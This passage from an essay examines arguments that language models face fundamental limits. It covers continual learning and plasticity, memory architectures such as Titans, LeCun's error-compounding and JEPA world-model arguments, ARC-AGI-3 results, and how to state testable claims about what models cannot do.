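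Defenders of language models reply that learning from the prompt counts as learning after deployment. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games this way. Defenders also point out that developers can now use reinforcement learning to train models on the results of the models' own attempts. Neither point fully answers Sutton, because a model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless something saves it, and reinforcement learning usually stops before release.

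A network that simply keeps training on new tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and their colleagues trained networks on 2,000 image tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the same as a simple linear model. Resetting a small number of little-used units throughout training, which changes the training method but not the architecture, prevented most of the loss. These were small image networks, so the experiment doesn't establish how badly a large language model would be affected.

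Other researchers have changed the architecture. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024) adds a memory that is a small neural network. Its weights change as the model reads, and change more when a token is surprising. Models with up to 760 million parameters outperformed transformers of similar size on several language tests and found particular items in texts of more than 2 million tokens. This improves memory within one long text, but the experiments didn't test whether a model could accumulate skills over months of use, which is what Sutton has in mind.

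### Planning with a model of the world

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that language models won't reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001, that probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000.

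The argument's weak point is its assumption that mistakes are irreversible. If the model corrects 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.00001, and the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises to 90%. Models that reason at length do sometimes correct themselves, so the formula is a good argument for error correction but doesn't set a fixed limit on what a language model can do.

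LeCun's other main argument concerns planning. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes systems that learn a model of the world and use it to predict the results of possible actions. Many details of the future are unpredictable, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, so LeCun wants the system to predict an abstract representation that leaves them out. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). To plan, the system searches for actions whose predicted result is close to its representation of the goal.

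Meta tested the idea on robots in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). The researchers trained a model with about 1 billion parameters on over a million hours of video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that had supplied no training data, robot arms guided by the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects with success rates of 65% to 80%. This is strong evidence that the approach can plan simple physical actions from little robot data. *V-JEPA 2* didn't compare the approach with language models on the same data and tasks, so the result isn't evidence that language models can't do the same.

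The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the broadest version of LeCun's claim. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", writing the rules as logical statements and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A general model trained largely on text can therefore build a usable model of a small world and plan with it. But these games have discrete moves and clear rules, while LeCun's argument mainly concerns continuous, noisy input such as video, where the relevant quantities are harder to write down.

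### Making "never" testable

"Language models can't reverse facts" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that a left-to-right transformer with any number of parameters, asked about B, will give A no higher a probability than a random name if it has seen the fact only as "A is B" and answers without tools or written steps. Berglund and colleagues' results support this version. Success with reversed training text doesn't contradict it, because a model trained on that text has not seen the fact only as "A is B".

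The description of the architecture has to include any feature that could remove the limit, because "transformer" alone covers designs with very different abilities. Such features include attention in both directions, repeated layers and a memory that changes during use. The claim also needs an input length, because a model may follow eight swaps of the cups correctly and fail at 8,000.

The help a model is allowed can matter even more. A transformer can track the cups if it writes out its steps, and a search engine can supply a missing birthday. GPT-6 Astra's score changed by 37 points depending on the harness. A claim about what a model can do on its own should therefore state what the model may write down, what it may keep between steps and how much computation it may use. It should also state what the training data contain, including any later training on similar tasks.

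How much evidence a test needs depends on how reliably the model must succeed. A model that gets none of 300 questions right could still succeed once in a thousand attempts. That rate would be useless for a calculator but might be enough for finding a proof that another program can check. Anyone claiming that a model can't do something should set a passing score above chance if guessing is possible, and should state whether one successful training run would refute the claim if success varies between runs.
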